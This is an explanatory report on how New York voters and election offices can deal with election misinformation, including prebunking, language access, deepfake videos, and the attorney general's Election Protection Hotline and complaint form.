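Election offices could prepare voters for misinformation in advance. *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (Nyhan, Stainfield and Weaver, 2024), a review of tests of nine interventions, distinguishes prebunking, which corrects a falsehood before people see it, from debunking, which corrects it afterwards. A county board could prebunk fake texts by telling voters how it announces polling place changes, so that a message arriving any other way would stand out.

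Federal law requires some counties to provide election materials in languages other than English, including Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Bengali in parts of New York City. A voter whose language isn't covered may have to ask a relative, a community group or a chatbot to translate an official page. A relative can easily translate an address, but a rule with exceptions is harder. Chatbots give worse answers to voting questions in Spanish than in English, so voters who can't easily use the official page may also get less reliable answers from a chatbot.

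Phone lines may be busy if many voters check the same false message with election offices at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false text reaches 100,000 people and 2% of them call an election office that afternoon. That would be 2,000 calls in a few hours, many of them to a county board that is also running an election. The lookup tool prevents some of these calls, since most people only need an address. It is less help to the people who most need to get through, those who are offline or can't find their registration.

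Election offices can't settle whether a video of a candidate is real, so voters need news coverage, a full recording or the candidate's own response. But candidates have an interest in denying damaging videos, and a false denial can seem plausible because people know that videos can be faked, an effect called the liar's dividend. Without independent evidence, voters may have to leave the question open, and a damaging video that appears the night before an election may still be unverified when the polls close.

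### The hotline and the complaint form

The attorney general's Election Protection Hotline has operated since November 2012. In 2026 it was open from 24 October to 4 November at 866-390-2992. *New York election hotline opens for early voting* (2026) lists its hours as 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., except on Election Day, when it ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., the same hours as the polls. Voters could also file a complaint online at any time, so someone who got a suspicious text at 8 p.m. during early voting could report it immediately but couldn't speak to the hotline until the next morning.

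The office's Voting Rights Section, part of its Civil Rights Bureau, coordinates the hotline. Attorneys and other staff review the calls and written complaints. Besides handling false information about voting, they help with registration problems, mail ballots and difficulties at polling places, and take reports of voter intimidation and improper demands for identification.

The office's options depend on the report. For the Rochester text, staff could contact the county board, which could confirm the real polling place and warn other voters. If the sender is identifiable, the office could also investigate whether the message broke the state law against deceiving voters. It can also respond to complaints under the other laws it enforces, including the New York Voting Rights Act, and it has gone to court over voter roll purges and early voting access. It can't recall a text that has reached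 thousands of phones, so a report mainly protects people who haven't acted on the message yet.

People can also use the online form to report manipulated media that lacks the required disclosure label. These complaints are harder for the office to act on because the labelling rule lets only the depicted candidate sue. A complaint could still alert the office to a message that breaks another law.

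Voters can also seek help elsewhere. In 2024 Jim Scheuerman, the Democratic commissioner of the Nassau County Board of Elections, asked voters to tell their local board about any third-party messages concerning their voting status or polling place. This makes sense for an urgent problem because the board can correct the information directly. NBC New York's *How do I report voter intimidation, fraud or irregularities on Election Day?* (2024) also listed the US Justice Department's voting section. In 2026 hundreds of volunteers served as poll monitors across the state and helped voters with urgent questions, according to readMedia's *AG James, Voting Rights Groups Get Out the Early Vote* (2026).

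The attorney general's office says its hotline has handled hundreds of complaints in some elections and thousands in others, about problems ranging from broken ballot scanners to intimidation. The announcements for 2024 and 2026 don't say how many complaints concerned false information, or how many of those involved AI. Nearly 2 million New Yorkers voted early in 2026, so even several thousand complaints would come from a tiny share of voters.

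A breakdown of reports by type, date and county would be useful even though many people never report what they see. It could show whether false polling places were reported in one county or in twenty, and how long the office took to respond. Recording how each person discovered the error would also give some idea of how often voters check with an election board before they act and how often they find out only when they arrive at the wrong place.
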